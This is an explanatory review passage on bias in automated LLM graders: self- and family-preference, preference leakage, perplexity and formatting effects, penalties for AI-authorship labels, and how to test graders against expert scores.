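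The 88% or 90% that the control removes can still make a ranking based on the grader's verdicts wrong. If a weak model grades its own answers against a much stronger model's, random votes will bring its win rate closer to 50% and make it look better than it is. The cause is poor judgement, and the same grader would raise any other weak model's win rate as much.

### What the matched control can miss

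Two answers can lose to the same rival even if one contains a small slip and the other is nonsense. This could explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed strongly biased against their own news summaries. The matched summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than the GPT models' own even when both lost to the same rival.

Roytburg and colleagues offer some reassurance about the other tasks. Graders with high win rates tended to have matches from models with similarly high win rates (correlation 0.85). Removing matches from the grader's own developer changed little, so family preference probably does not hide much self-preference. When they kept only matches with the same wrong final answer as the grader's, the difference for Qwen2.5-32B stayed at about 12 points across mathematics, factual questions and programming. Agreement with its own wrong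 answer therefore cannot explain this model's preference.

The control covers only inferior answers, so it would miss favouritism in how a grader treats good ones. For example, a grader might recognise 90% of its own good answers but only 80% of other models' equally good answers. On open-ended tasks, reference judges decide which answers are inferior, so any bias they have affects the control. The mathematics results use only 20 to 144 inferior answers per model, too few to rule out a modest preference where none appeared.

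### Newer models and answers without a style

The models in the matched test are now old. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task that removes writing style. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

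After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, models favoured their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. The average fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two models that gave nearly the same scores to everything. Before adjustment, several models showed larger gaps. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, GPT-5.5 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51, but nearly every grader scored Kimi's selections highly.

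Although the average effect was near zero, some models may favour their own selections while others mark them down. When the researchers let the effect differ between graders, it typically varied by about half a point around the average. Yang and colleagues found a similar mixture among their 20 models. The sentence-selection experiment also used ready-made sentences, which removed each model's own writing style, so a grader could still favour its own written answers for their style.

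## Why would a grader favour some authors?

The best-supported explanation is that graders overrate text that is familiar to them and polished, well-formatted text. Models produce such text more often than people do, so a grader that overrates it would favour model-written answers even without identifying their author. A grader's own answers and those of related models are usually the most familiar to it, which could also produce self-preference and family preference. There is less evidence that graders favour their own answers because they recognise them. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and none shows how much each cause contributes to either bias.

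### Recognising its own writing

A grader might favour its own answers because it recognises them as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that also contained human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model its own summary and another summary of the same article, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, averaged over both orders of the summaries.

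GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles. Both models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with accuracy.

Any extra training might have had this effect, so the researchers also trained copies of the models on tasks unrelated to recognition, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. In these copies, preference had the same linear relationship with recognition. The training had not improved the models' summaries either, since graders slightly preferred the ones written before it.

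But the recognition and preference questions both present two summaries and require an answer of "1" or "2". A model that has learned to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes. Training also made the models more confident, which pushes both measures away from the midpoint. Either effect could make recognition and preference rise together without one causing the other.

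The results for individual pairs of summaries are mixed. On one collection, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 after training, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues call their results evidence for the idea, not proof. They had no human verdicts on which summaries were better, and the matched control by Roytburg and colleagues suggests that poor judgement can account for most self-preference in such tests.

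Self-recognition also cannot explain a bias against human authors when the grader wrote none of the competing answers, as in the physics experiment. A grader might instead recognise machine writing in general and favour it. The two main graders in that experiment identified the source of every plan, but this does not show that recognition affected their scores. Researchers could test this directly by training a grader to spot machine writing and checking whether its bias against human authors grew.

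### Familiar text

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted the words that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each actual word. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. (Models actually work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

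A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that this low perplexity causes self-preference. By their measure, GPT-4 had a strong bias towards its own answers. Its choice matched people's in 94.5% of the comparisons where people preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's.

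They used a public collection of conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. For each of six open models, they calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the model and the human voters chose the more predictable (lower-perplexity) one. Four of the six models favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. For those four, the pattern was nearly the same whether or not the pair included the model's own answer, so authorship seemed to make little difference once perplexity was equal.

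This is a correlation, and predictable answers may have other qualities that raise automated graders' scores more than people's. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference. One of the four models, from the OpenAssistant project, slightly underrated its own answers overall, although familiarity should have had the opposite effect.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern for family preference. Their graders typically gave each word a probability of about 50% in answers from their own model family and 25% in answers from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). The odds that a grader would favour an answer were 1.35 times as high if it came from the grader's own family, but this fell to 1.12 times once the researchers accounted for the difference in perplexity.

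This is a 61% reduction on the analysis's logarithmic scale, and the remaining preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers warn against reading 61% as the share of the preference that familiarity causes, because something else could make same-family answers both more predictable and more appealing to the grader. They also measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer. A stronger experiment would vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

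Familiarity could also put human authors at a disadvantage, because models predict one another's text more easily than people's. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the perplexity of 200 samples with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The average was 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text, although the two ranges overlapped widely. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), which compares people's and models' stories about sequences of film images, reports substantially higher perplexity for human text with every model used to measure it.

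A grader could therefore mark people down without favouring any particular model. This fits the physics experiment, where both main graders overrated the plans of all three models, including one from a developer unrelated to either grader. The explanation is plausible but not established. To test it, researchers would need to repeat the analysis by Awuni and colleagues with human and model answers that experts rate equally, and check whether accounting for perplexity shrinks the gap.

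Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity matters much, based on their experiment with story ingredients. Each model made characteristic choices, so a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a given selection with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. A model's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet on average the models did not favour them. But the sentences were ready-made, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of familiar wording.

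### Formatting and phrasing

Graders may also favour particular features of style. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested formatting by itself. For each of 50 questions, a model produced two versions of an answer with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type in chatbot replies. Five graders compared the versions in both orders. An unbiased grader would have called them a tie.

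Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown over prose by a margin of 76 percentage points. The margin was 72 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for GPT-4o.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. Soumik and a volunteer therefore judged 30 of the pairs themselves:

| Who judged the 30 pairs | Chose the Markdown version |
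|---|---|
| Two people | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

The human figure is rough because the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik estimates the true rate could be as high as 70%, which would still be well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models, but close to Llama's.

The graders' preference also varied by subject. It was strong for mathematics and factual questions, at 100 and 90 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For creative writing, Gemini's preference fell to 25 points, Claude had none, and GPT-4o preferred prose by 45 points. Formatting could therefore matter for research plans or exam answers if models use headings and bullet points more than people do, but it is unlikely to explain much of the bias on short stories.

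A preference for Markdown is also a poor explanation for self-preference if most graders share it. A model that uses a lot of formatting would then gain marks from most graders, not just from itself.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested phrasing. They wrote correct answers in standard academic English to 60 questions, divided equally between mathematics, programming and essays. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, which gave 180 new versions. One version had grammar mistakes, one used informal language ("and boom x = 4"), and one had phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models scored everything from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and ignore grammar, style and informality. The essays still lost marks:

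| Change to the essay | Marks lost with Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost with Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Answers in mathematics and programming lost almost no points. The largest loss was 0.40 points, when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. This supports the idea that graders rely less on impressions when an answer is easy to check.

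The study has no human scores for the rewritten versions, because the researchers set one score per question. Teachers might have taken off marks too, since turning an essay into slang may weaken its argument even if the main points stay the same. The marks lost are therefore not adjusted for what experts would have deducted.

The penalty would bias a grader against human authors wherever people write informally or make mistakes more often than models do. It would affect students writing in a second language most. But mistakes cannot explain the gap in the physics experiment, because ChatGPT had already corrected the typing and grammar in the human plans.

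Style and familiarity are hard to separate. Slang and unusual phrasing are probably less predictable to a model than standard academic English, so a grader that penalises them may be responding to perplexity. Neither experiment measured this.

### Learning from the same text

Developers often train a new model on answers that another model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grader favours "student" models that learned from its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were the "teachers", and each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. They then compared one teacher's students with another's, using both teachers as graders.

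For each student, they compared the win rate W that its own teacher gave it with the win rate from the other teacher. Their formula simplifies to:

leakage = (W(own) − W(other)) / (W(own) + W(other))

The final score is the average for the two students. If GPT-4o gives its student 62% of the wins and Gemini gives that same student 38%, the score is 24%. These are the scores, averaged over two sets of questions:

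| Teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both graders judge the same answers, so better answers from one student cannot explain the scores. But every large score involves Gemini, and the formula cannot identify which grader is biased. If GPT-4o gives its student more wins than Gemini does, then Gemini must give its own student more wins than GPT-4o does, so a bias in one grader can produce the same score as a bias in both. GPT-4o and Llama may also favour similar answers, which would hide any bias towards their own students when the two are compared.

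The effect weakened when the graders were less closely related to the teachers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as graders, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. But it stayed at about 20% when the students wrote the training answers for another set of models and the original teachers graded those models. A grader could therefore favour a rival developer's model that learned from its text indirectly. This might explain some of the preferences between unrelated developers' models in the image-caption study.

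Li and colleagues' results suggest that student models pick up their teacher's way of writing. The score was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' verdicts on pairs of answers instead of from the teachers' own answers. Given a student's answer, a small text classifier picked the right teacher out of three 82% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When asked to recognise their students' answers, the teachers were right only 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. They still favoured those answers, which suggests that a grader does not need to identify an author to favour it.

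The researchers then had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. For GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama's and Gemini's students, it fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Style and formatting therefore seem to account for part of the effect. But having the same model rewrite all the answers may also have made them more alike in other ways.

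Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that removing differences in style can reduce self-preference. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, then recalculated the DBG score, which is the win rate a grader gives its own answers minus the win rate the reference judges give them. With an "attractive" style, the score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. With a humorous style, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Differences in style may therefore cause much of the self-preference in these small models, but not all of it.

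They also trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations, and the scores were then 2.1 and 1.1 points. For comparison, the paper gives 10.5 and 2.1 in one place and 6.1 and 7.6 in another under the same model names, so the labels are probably wrong somewhere. The new scores are lower than either set, but the reference judges could be off by about three points, so only the larger reductions mean much.

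A test with newer graders found no sign of leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, trained two small models on different amounts of Claude-written data and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol grade the results. If Claude favoured models that had learned from its text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the amount of data increased. No measure showed this for both small models, and the two often moved in opposite directions. The smallest training set had 1,000 examples, however, so the test would miss a preference that had already reached full strength by that point.

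### Inside the grader

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined activations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads. In three open models, misleading cues, such as a claim that most reviewers liked the answer, shifted the activations in consistent directions. Adding such a shift while the model read a neutral answer changed the score much as the cue had. Subtracting the shift while the model read an answer with the cue brought the score back towards its original level. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

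This shows that the shifts can change scores, but the study tests authorship only through explicit labels, such as "GPT-4:" in front of the answer or a note about the author's social group. It does not show how authorship affects scores when answers are unlabelled. The same method could test this with human and model answers that experts rate equally. If subtracting the typical difference in activations between the two closed the gap in scores, researchers could check whether that difference reflects perplexity, formatting or something else.

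## Does naming the author change the score?

Most automated graders score the same text lower under a chatbot's name than under a person's. In tests of ordinary writing, the difference was typically 0.1 or 0.2 points out of 10. It was much larger when graders chose between two literary passages and, for some graders, when researchers declared that AI had done all their work.

These results come from label experiments, in which the text stays the same and only the stated author changes. If a grader gives an essay 7 points under a student's name and 6 under ChatGPT's, changing the label lowered the score by one point. The experiment needs no expert scores, because the essay is equally good both times. But it measures only the effect of the name, and a grader unaffected by names could still overrate unlabelled machine-written text.

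### Choosing between two literary passages

Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this in *The human-authorship halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took English translations of 30 versions and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of those styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages matched the style better. Some saw the passages without authors' names, some with the correct names, and some with the names swapped.

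| Labels | People's choices that went to GPT-4's version | Models' choices that went to GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

When the labels were swapped, GPT-4's share rose by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. Both passages' labels changed at once, so these figures combine the penalty for an AI label with the benefit of a human one. Every model showed a larger effect than the average for people.

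The effect was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" as with the original labels, which named Queneau, so a preference for a famous writer is unlikely to explain it. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, where 14 models judged passages written by all 14 and swapping the labels made a difference of 25.8 points.

One of the 30 styles bans the letter "e", and an author's name has no bearing on whether a text obeys that rule. In other cases a label might sometimes be useful evidence, since a grader that is unsure about a text could reasonably consider who wrote it. The human translation obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases with the true labels and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as a human author's. People moved the other way, from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33, though all these numbers are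 small.

The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Models praised the translator's phonetic spelling of a Cockney accent under the true labels, but one called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. Haverals and Martin collected 1,204 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels. In 30% of these pairs, the argument switched to favour the other text. Arguments about clarity switched only 9% of the time.

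### A name in the filename

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested newer graders with a less prominent label, the filename. Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, used four of his own unpublished texts: an article about junior chess, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an answer to an economics exam question and part of a book. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each grader scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, which gave 10,944 scores in total.

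The table shows how many points each name added or removed compared with the plain filename, calculated from the paper's results:

| Name in the filename | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The grader's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| Rival families (average) | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

Popov had registered his predictions in advance, and they fared unevenly:

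- Chatbots' names would score lower than the average of "Sergey" and no name. This held for GPT and Gemini. Claude scored them 0.12 points higher, but only because it marked down files with no name. It gave chatbots' names about the same score as "Sergey".
- Rival chatbots' names would score lower than no name. This also held for GPT and Gemini but not for Claude.
- A grader would favour its own family's name over its rivals'. Only Gemini did, by 0.05 points.
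- "Chen" would score lower than the average of "Sergey" and no name. No grader showed this clearly, although Claude and Gemini gave "Chen" about 0.05 points less than "Sergey".

The effects on individual texts can be larger than the averages suggest. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for the exam answer and 0.35 points less for the book extract. A grader can therefore look fair on average and still score one author's work unfairly because of the name.

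With only four texts, these differences could have been specific to Popov's writing, so he ran a second study with 90 texts written by models. The pattern was similar. A little over 60% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts for GPT and Gemini, compared with only about 18% for Claude, where the rest depended on the text.

The effect may also depend on how the grader receives the file. Popov's main experiment put the filename in the prompt along with the text, and Claude's name in the filename raised the score Claude gave the exam answer by about 0.7 points. When Claude opened the answer as an uploaded file, its name lowered the score by about 0.3 points. The upload test covered only one text and one grader.

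### Declaring the use of AI

Authors increasingly have to supply such labels themselves. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to state how its authors used AI. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, made up to nine versions of each of 150 of these papers, changing only that statement. The declared AI use ranged from none, through help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that ran the experiments and an AI that did everything.

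Six automated graders produced 23,652 reviews. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. The table shows the average change in rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the "no AI" version when graders rated without first writing a review. An asterisk marks a change that is unlikely to be due to chance.

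| Grader | AI helped with the writing | AI agent ran the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11* | −2.42* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19* | −0.37* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48* | −0.52* |

No grader changed its ratings significantly for AI help with writing, nor did those tested on AI help with code or research. The results are precise enough to make a penalty of more than about 0.2 points unlikely for any of these uses. All six graders marked papers down when AI had done everything, but the penalty varied greatly. Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty shrank from 4.12 points to 0.51 when the model wrote a review before giving its rating.

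Lowering a rating for this reason may be fair, since a reader might reasonably trust experiments less if no person had checked them. The "AI did everything" statement was also the only one describing AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the paper. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the work more closely, whereas these graders lowered the rating without checking any code or data. The case for a lower rating is weaker for the research-agent statement, in which the authors said they had reviewed each step and took responsibility, but three graders still gave papers lower marks when it was included.

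Even a small penalty can change which papers a conference accepts. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers on one grader's verdict, then switched the statement on one accepted paper at a time to the research-agent one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had lowered its ratings by only 0.19 points on average, but it rejected 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than it would have if it had reviewed them again unchanged. Many papers had the same rating, so a paper that lost one level could fall below a large group of others.

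The baseline was always an explicit statement that the authors had used no AI. None of the 160 real statements the researchers read made that claim, and the experiment does not show how graders would rate a paper with no statement.

Other label experiments, which Leysen and colleagues summarise, suggest that it also matters which AI the label names. In one by Saraf and colleagues, Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them, whichever model had written the text. In another, by Marioriyad and colleagues, graders preferred answers labelled as a human's or an expert's but did not mention the label in their justifications. A name may therefore affect a verdict without appearing in the grader's explanation.

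### Human readers

People also mark down work they believe a machine wrote, even when they like the work. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and told each reader that a person or an AI had written it. Some of these labels were false. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher on average, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's report on the article in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) puts ChatGPT's lead at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement.

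The penalty for an AI label is well established for creative writing. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments on it with 27,491 participants. But the label may not affect people's behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people part of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Those who saw the AI label judged the story more harshly, but they would give up as much money and do as much work to finish reading it as those who saw the human label.

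Specialists may react differently. Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning experts read research abstracts written by people, written by a model, or written by people and edited by a model. Experts who knew the source of each abstract rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess, and they most often chose the model-edited version.

In ordinary grading, readers often aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote a text, so they rely on their own suspicions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers for an American master's programme rate up to 100 real application essays each. A detection program had classified half of the essays as AI-written. The officers rated each essay's quality on one six-point scale and the likelihood that AI had written it on another.

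Each step towards "very likely AI" in an officer's judgement was associated with a quality rating 0.13 points lower. The difference was still 0.11 points after the researchers accounted for an automated measure of essay quality, the detector's verdict and the applicant's background. The detector's verdict made no clear difference of its own, so the lower ratings were associated with the officers' suspicion rather than with likely AI use.

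This is weaker evidence than a label experiment, because the researchers did not control what the officers believed about who wrote each essay. A dull essay might earn a low rating and make officers suspect AI. The programme had also banned AI, so officers may have been punishing a broken rule rather than judging the writing.

Actual admissions decisions fit the same pattern. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of facts about the applicant. The gap grew to 2.6 points when they also adjusted for essay quality, because the AI-written essays were better on average.

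### Why both biases can be true

Automated graders often overrate model-written text in blind comparisons, yet they mark text down when it is labelled as AI-written. These findings are compatible because the graders respond to the wording in the first case and to the stated author in the second. The story experiment found both responses in people, and Popov's second study found both in automated graders.

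For that study, models from the three graders' families wrote the 90 texts, and the graders scored each one with and without names. The results, in points out of 10, were:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own family's texts, with no name | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| Effect of a chatbot's name instead of a person's | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

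GPT and Gemini favoured their own families' writing when the author was unnamed, but marked texts down when the filename named a chatbot. The preference was several times larger than the penalty, so a label would not have cancelled it. Claude underrated its own family's texts and also marked labelled texts down. No experts rated the texts, so these preferences are measured against the other graders' scores.

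Graders do not seem to apply the penalty merely because they can identify the author. The main graders in the physics experiment could tell which plans were written by models, and they still favoured those plans. Haverals and Martin think that models learned from human writing, and from the human preferences used to train them, to devalue work labelled as AI-generated, but they did not test this.

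One bias can occur without the other. In the Queneau experiment, when the passages had no labels, the models had no preference for GPT-4's and chose them slightly less often than people did. The models underrated machine writing only when a label identified it.

If a grader has both biases, authors who use AI score best by hiding it, because they gain from the AI's style and avoid the penalty for disclosure. Many already have a reason to hide it. In the 2025 admissions round that Isley and colleagues studied, all applicants had signed a statement that they had not used AI, but 56% submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI.

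## How should a grader be tested against experts?

In a fair test, experts and automated graders score the same answers without knowing who wrote them. The test then compares how much each group's scores differ between sources. It might need about 112 answers per source to detect a bias of 0.3 points. The result also depends on the experts, who often disagree. In HealthBench, OpenAI's large 2025 test of medical advice, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases they judged.

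### Collecting the answers

Every source should get the same questions and the same instructions, including any limit on length. A test of bias against human-written answers needs some answers that people wrote without AI. A signed promise is not enough, since most of the master's applicants signed one and then submitted AI-written essays. Supervising the writing solves this. Using texts from before chatbots existed does too, but a model may have been trained on them, which could make them unusually familiar to it.

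Answers from different sources should overlap in quality. If every model answer is better than every human one, there are no equally good human and model answers to compare, and any estimate of bias relies on assumptions about how the grader uses its scale. Including both weak and strong models, and both beginners and experienced people, usually gives enough overlap. A small trial with one or two experts will show whether there is enough.

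Testers should collect all the answers before grading starts. In the olympiad study by Petrov and colleagues, the solutions added after the first round of grading were not fully anonymous.

Experts should also write the rubric, and do so before they see the answers. A rubric drafted by a model may describe the kind of answer that model would write. Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro draft the rubrics for their university proofs, and experts then revised them. The researchers reduced a related risk by telling the experts to give full credit to any valid proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution.

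### Hiding the author

Testers should remove names from the text and replace filenames with random codes, since a name in a filename can change a score. They should then remove headings, bold type and other formatting. A simple program should do this, because a language model might rewrite the sentences as well.

Even in mathematics, a grader's scores can vary with formatting. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code that produces mathematical symbols. Proofs with denser LaTeX tended to get higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, but not from GPT-5.2 Pro. The correlations are weak and don't control for proof quality, but if a grader does favour denser LaTeX, a source that uses more symbols could gain an advantage.

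Testers should keep an unedited copy of every answer, because editing can remove or add signs of authorship. In the physics experiment, ChatGPT corrected the human plans, which may have made them read slightly more like a model's. Graders can score both the edited and unedited versions. If the bias shrinks when formatting is removed, formatting was probably part of the cause. If only the edited version shows no bias, that result does not apply to answers as people submit them.

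### Scoring the answers

At least two experts and several automated graders should score every answer, each working alone and in a different random order. The experts need some training and checks. For example, Spiliopoulou and colleagues mixed in altered answers that deserved low marks on particular criteria, and removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark them down.

Once all the scores are in, testers should ask the experts and the graders to guess who wrote each answer. The guesses show how well the test hid the authors. Asking earlier could draw attention to authorship and change the scores.

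Researchers should use automated graders from several model families and report each grader's results separately. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing medical models in pairs. Three models judged each pair in both orders, and a judge's verdict counted as a tie if its choice changed with the order. One pair was MedGemma, a medical model built on Google's Gemma, and a medical version of Apertus, a model from another family. By majority vote, Apertus won 35.8% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, but it won 41.4% with a Gemma judge and only 28.9% with a Qwen judge. If family preference explained this gap, Apertus would have done worse with the Gemma judge than with the Qwen judge.

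### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the scores can find a bias, or avoid finding one, by trying different graders, criteria and exclusions. Researchers should therefore write down beforehand which comparison is the main one, which experts set the standard, the version and prompt they will use for each grader, how they will handle missing scores, and the smallest bias that would matter.

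Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) set such a rule in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts part of HealthBench to Japan. Before comparing nine candidate graders, they chose a measure of agreement with physicians and decided that a grader was good enough if it was unlikely to be more than 0.03 below the best one on that measure. Among those, they would prefer a model they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one. They would exclude any grader that gave unreadable verdicts more than 1% of the time or often changed its verdicts when it graded the same answers again.

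A stated minimum also lets testers conclude that a grader is fair. A result that is "not statistically significant" may only mean that the test was too small. Dubois and colleagues suggest defining a range of effects around zero that are too small to matter. If the whole interval of plausible values falls inside this range, the effect is negligible in practice. If the interval extends beyond the range on both sides, the test is inconclusive.

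### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the aim is to detect a bias of 0.3 points. For each answer, subtract the experts' average score from the grader's. Source bias is the difference between the averages of these figures for the two sources. If the figures within each source have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the number of answers needed from each source is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 112

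The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no bias. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real bias of this size four times out of five. The number rises steeply as the bias gets smaller:

| Bias to detect (points) | Answers needed from each source |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 112 |
| 0.15 | 447 |
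| 0.1 | 1,005 |

A handful of answers can therefore be enough to detect a bias as large as the one in the physics experiment, but detecting a typical family preference of a few hundredths of a point takes thousands.

The calculation assumes that all the answers are independent, but they are not when questions repeat. Repetition can lower or raise the number of answers needed. If both sources answer the same questions, some of the scatter cancels out, because a question on which the grader is unusually generous raises both sources' scores. If the grader-minus-expert differences for the two answers to a question have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed falls by 30%, to 79 questions with one answer from each source.

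Several answers from one source to the same question have the opposite effect, because they tend to share the same strengths and mistakes. With m answers to each question and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of answers rises by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. Each source then needs 179 answers instead of 112, or 45 questions with four answers each. (This formula assumes that the sources answer different questions. When they answer the same ones, the two effects partly offset each other.)

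The same problem arises when graders give many verdicts on each answer. Hisada and colleagues had 997 verdicts on individual criteria, but these covered only 77 responses. A response that is wrong about a drug may fail several criteria at once, so the verdicts are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 77 cases at random from the 77, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result from all the verdicts on those cases. They did this 2,000 times and used the spread of the results. A test for source bias can resample whole questions in the same way.

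Having more experts grade each answer also reduces the number of answers needed, but not always the total number of expert gradings. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in the grader-minus-expert figures comes from a single expert's errors. Averaging three experts would halve the total variance, so 56 answers per source would be enough instead of 112, but they would require 168 expert gradings per source instead of 112. If the only goal is to estimate an average bias, spreading the experts over more answers takes fewer gradings. At least some answers still need several experts to show how much the experts disagree.

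### From scores to an estimate of bias

Take an invented test with these average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Human-written answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Automated grader | 3.9 | 4.4 |

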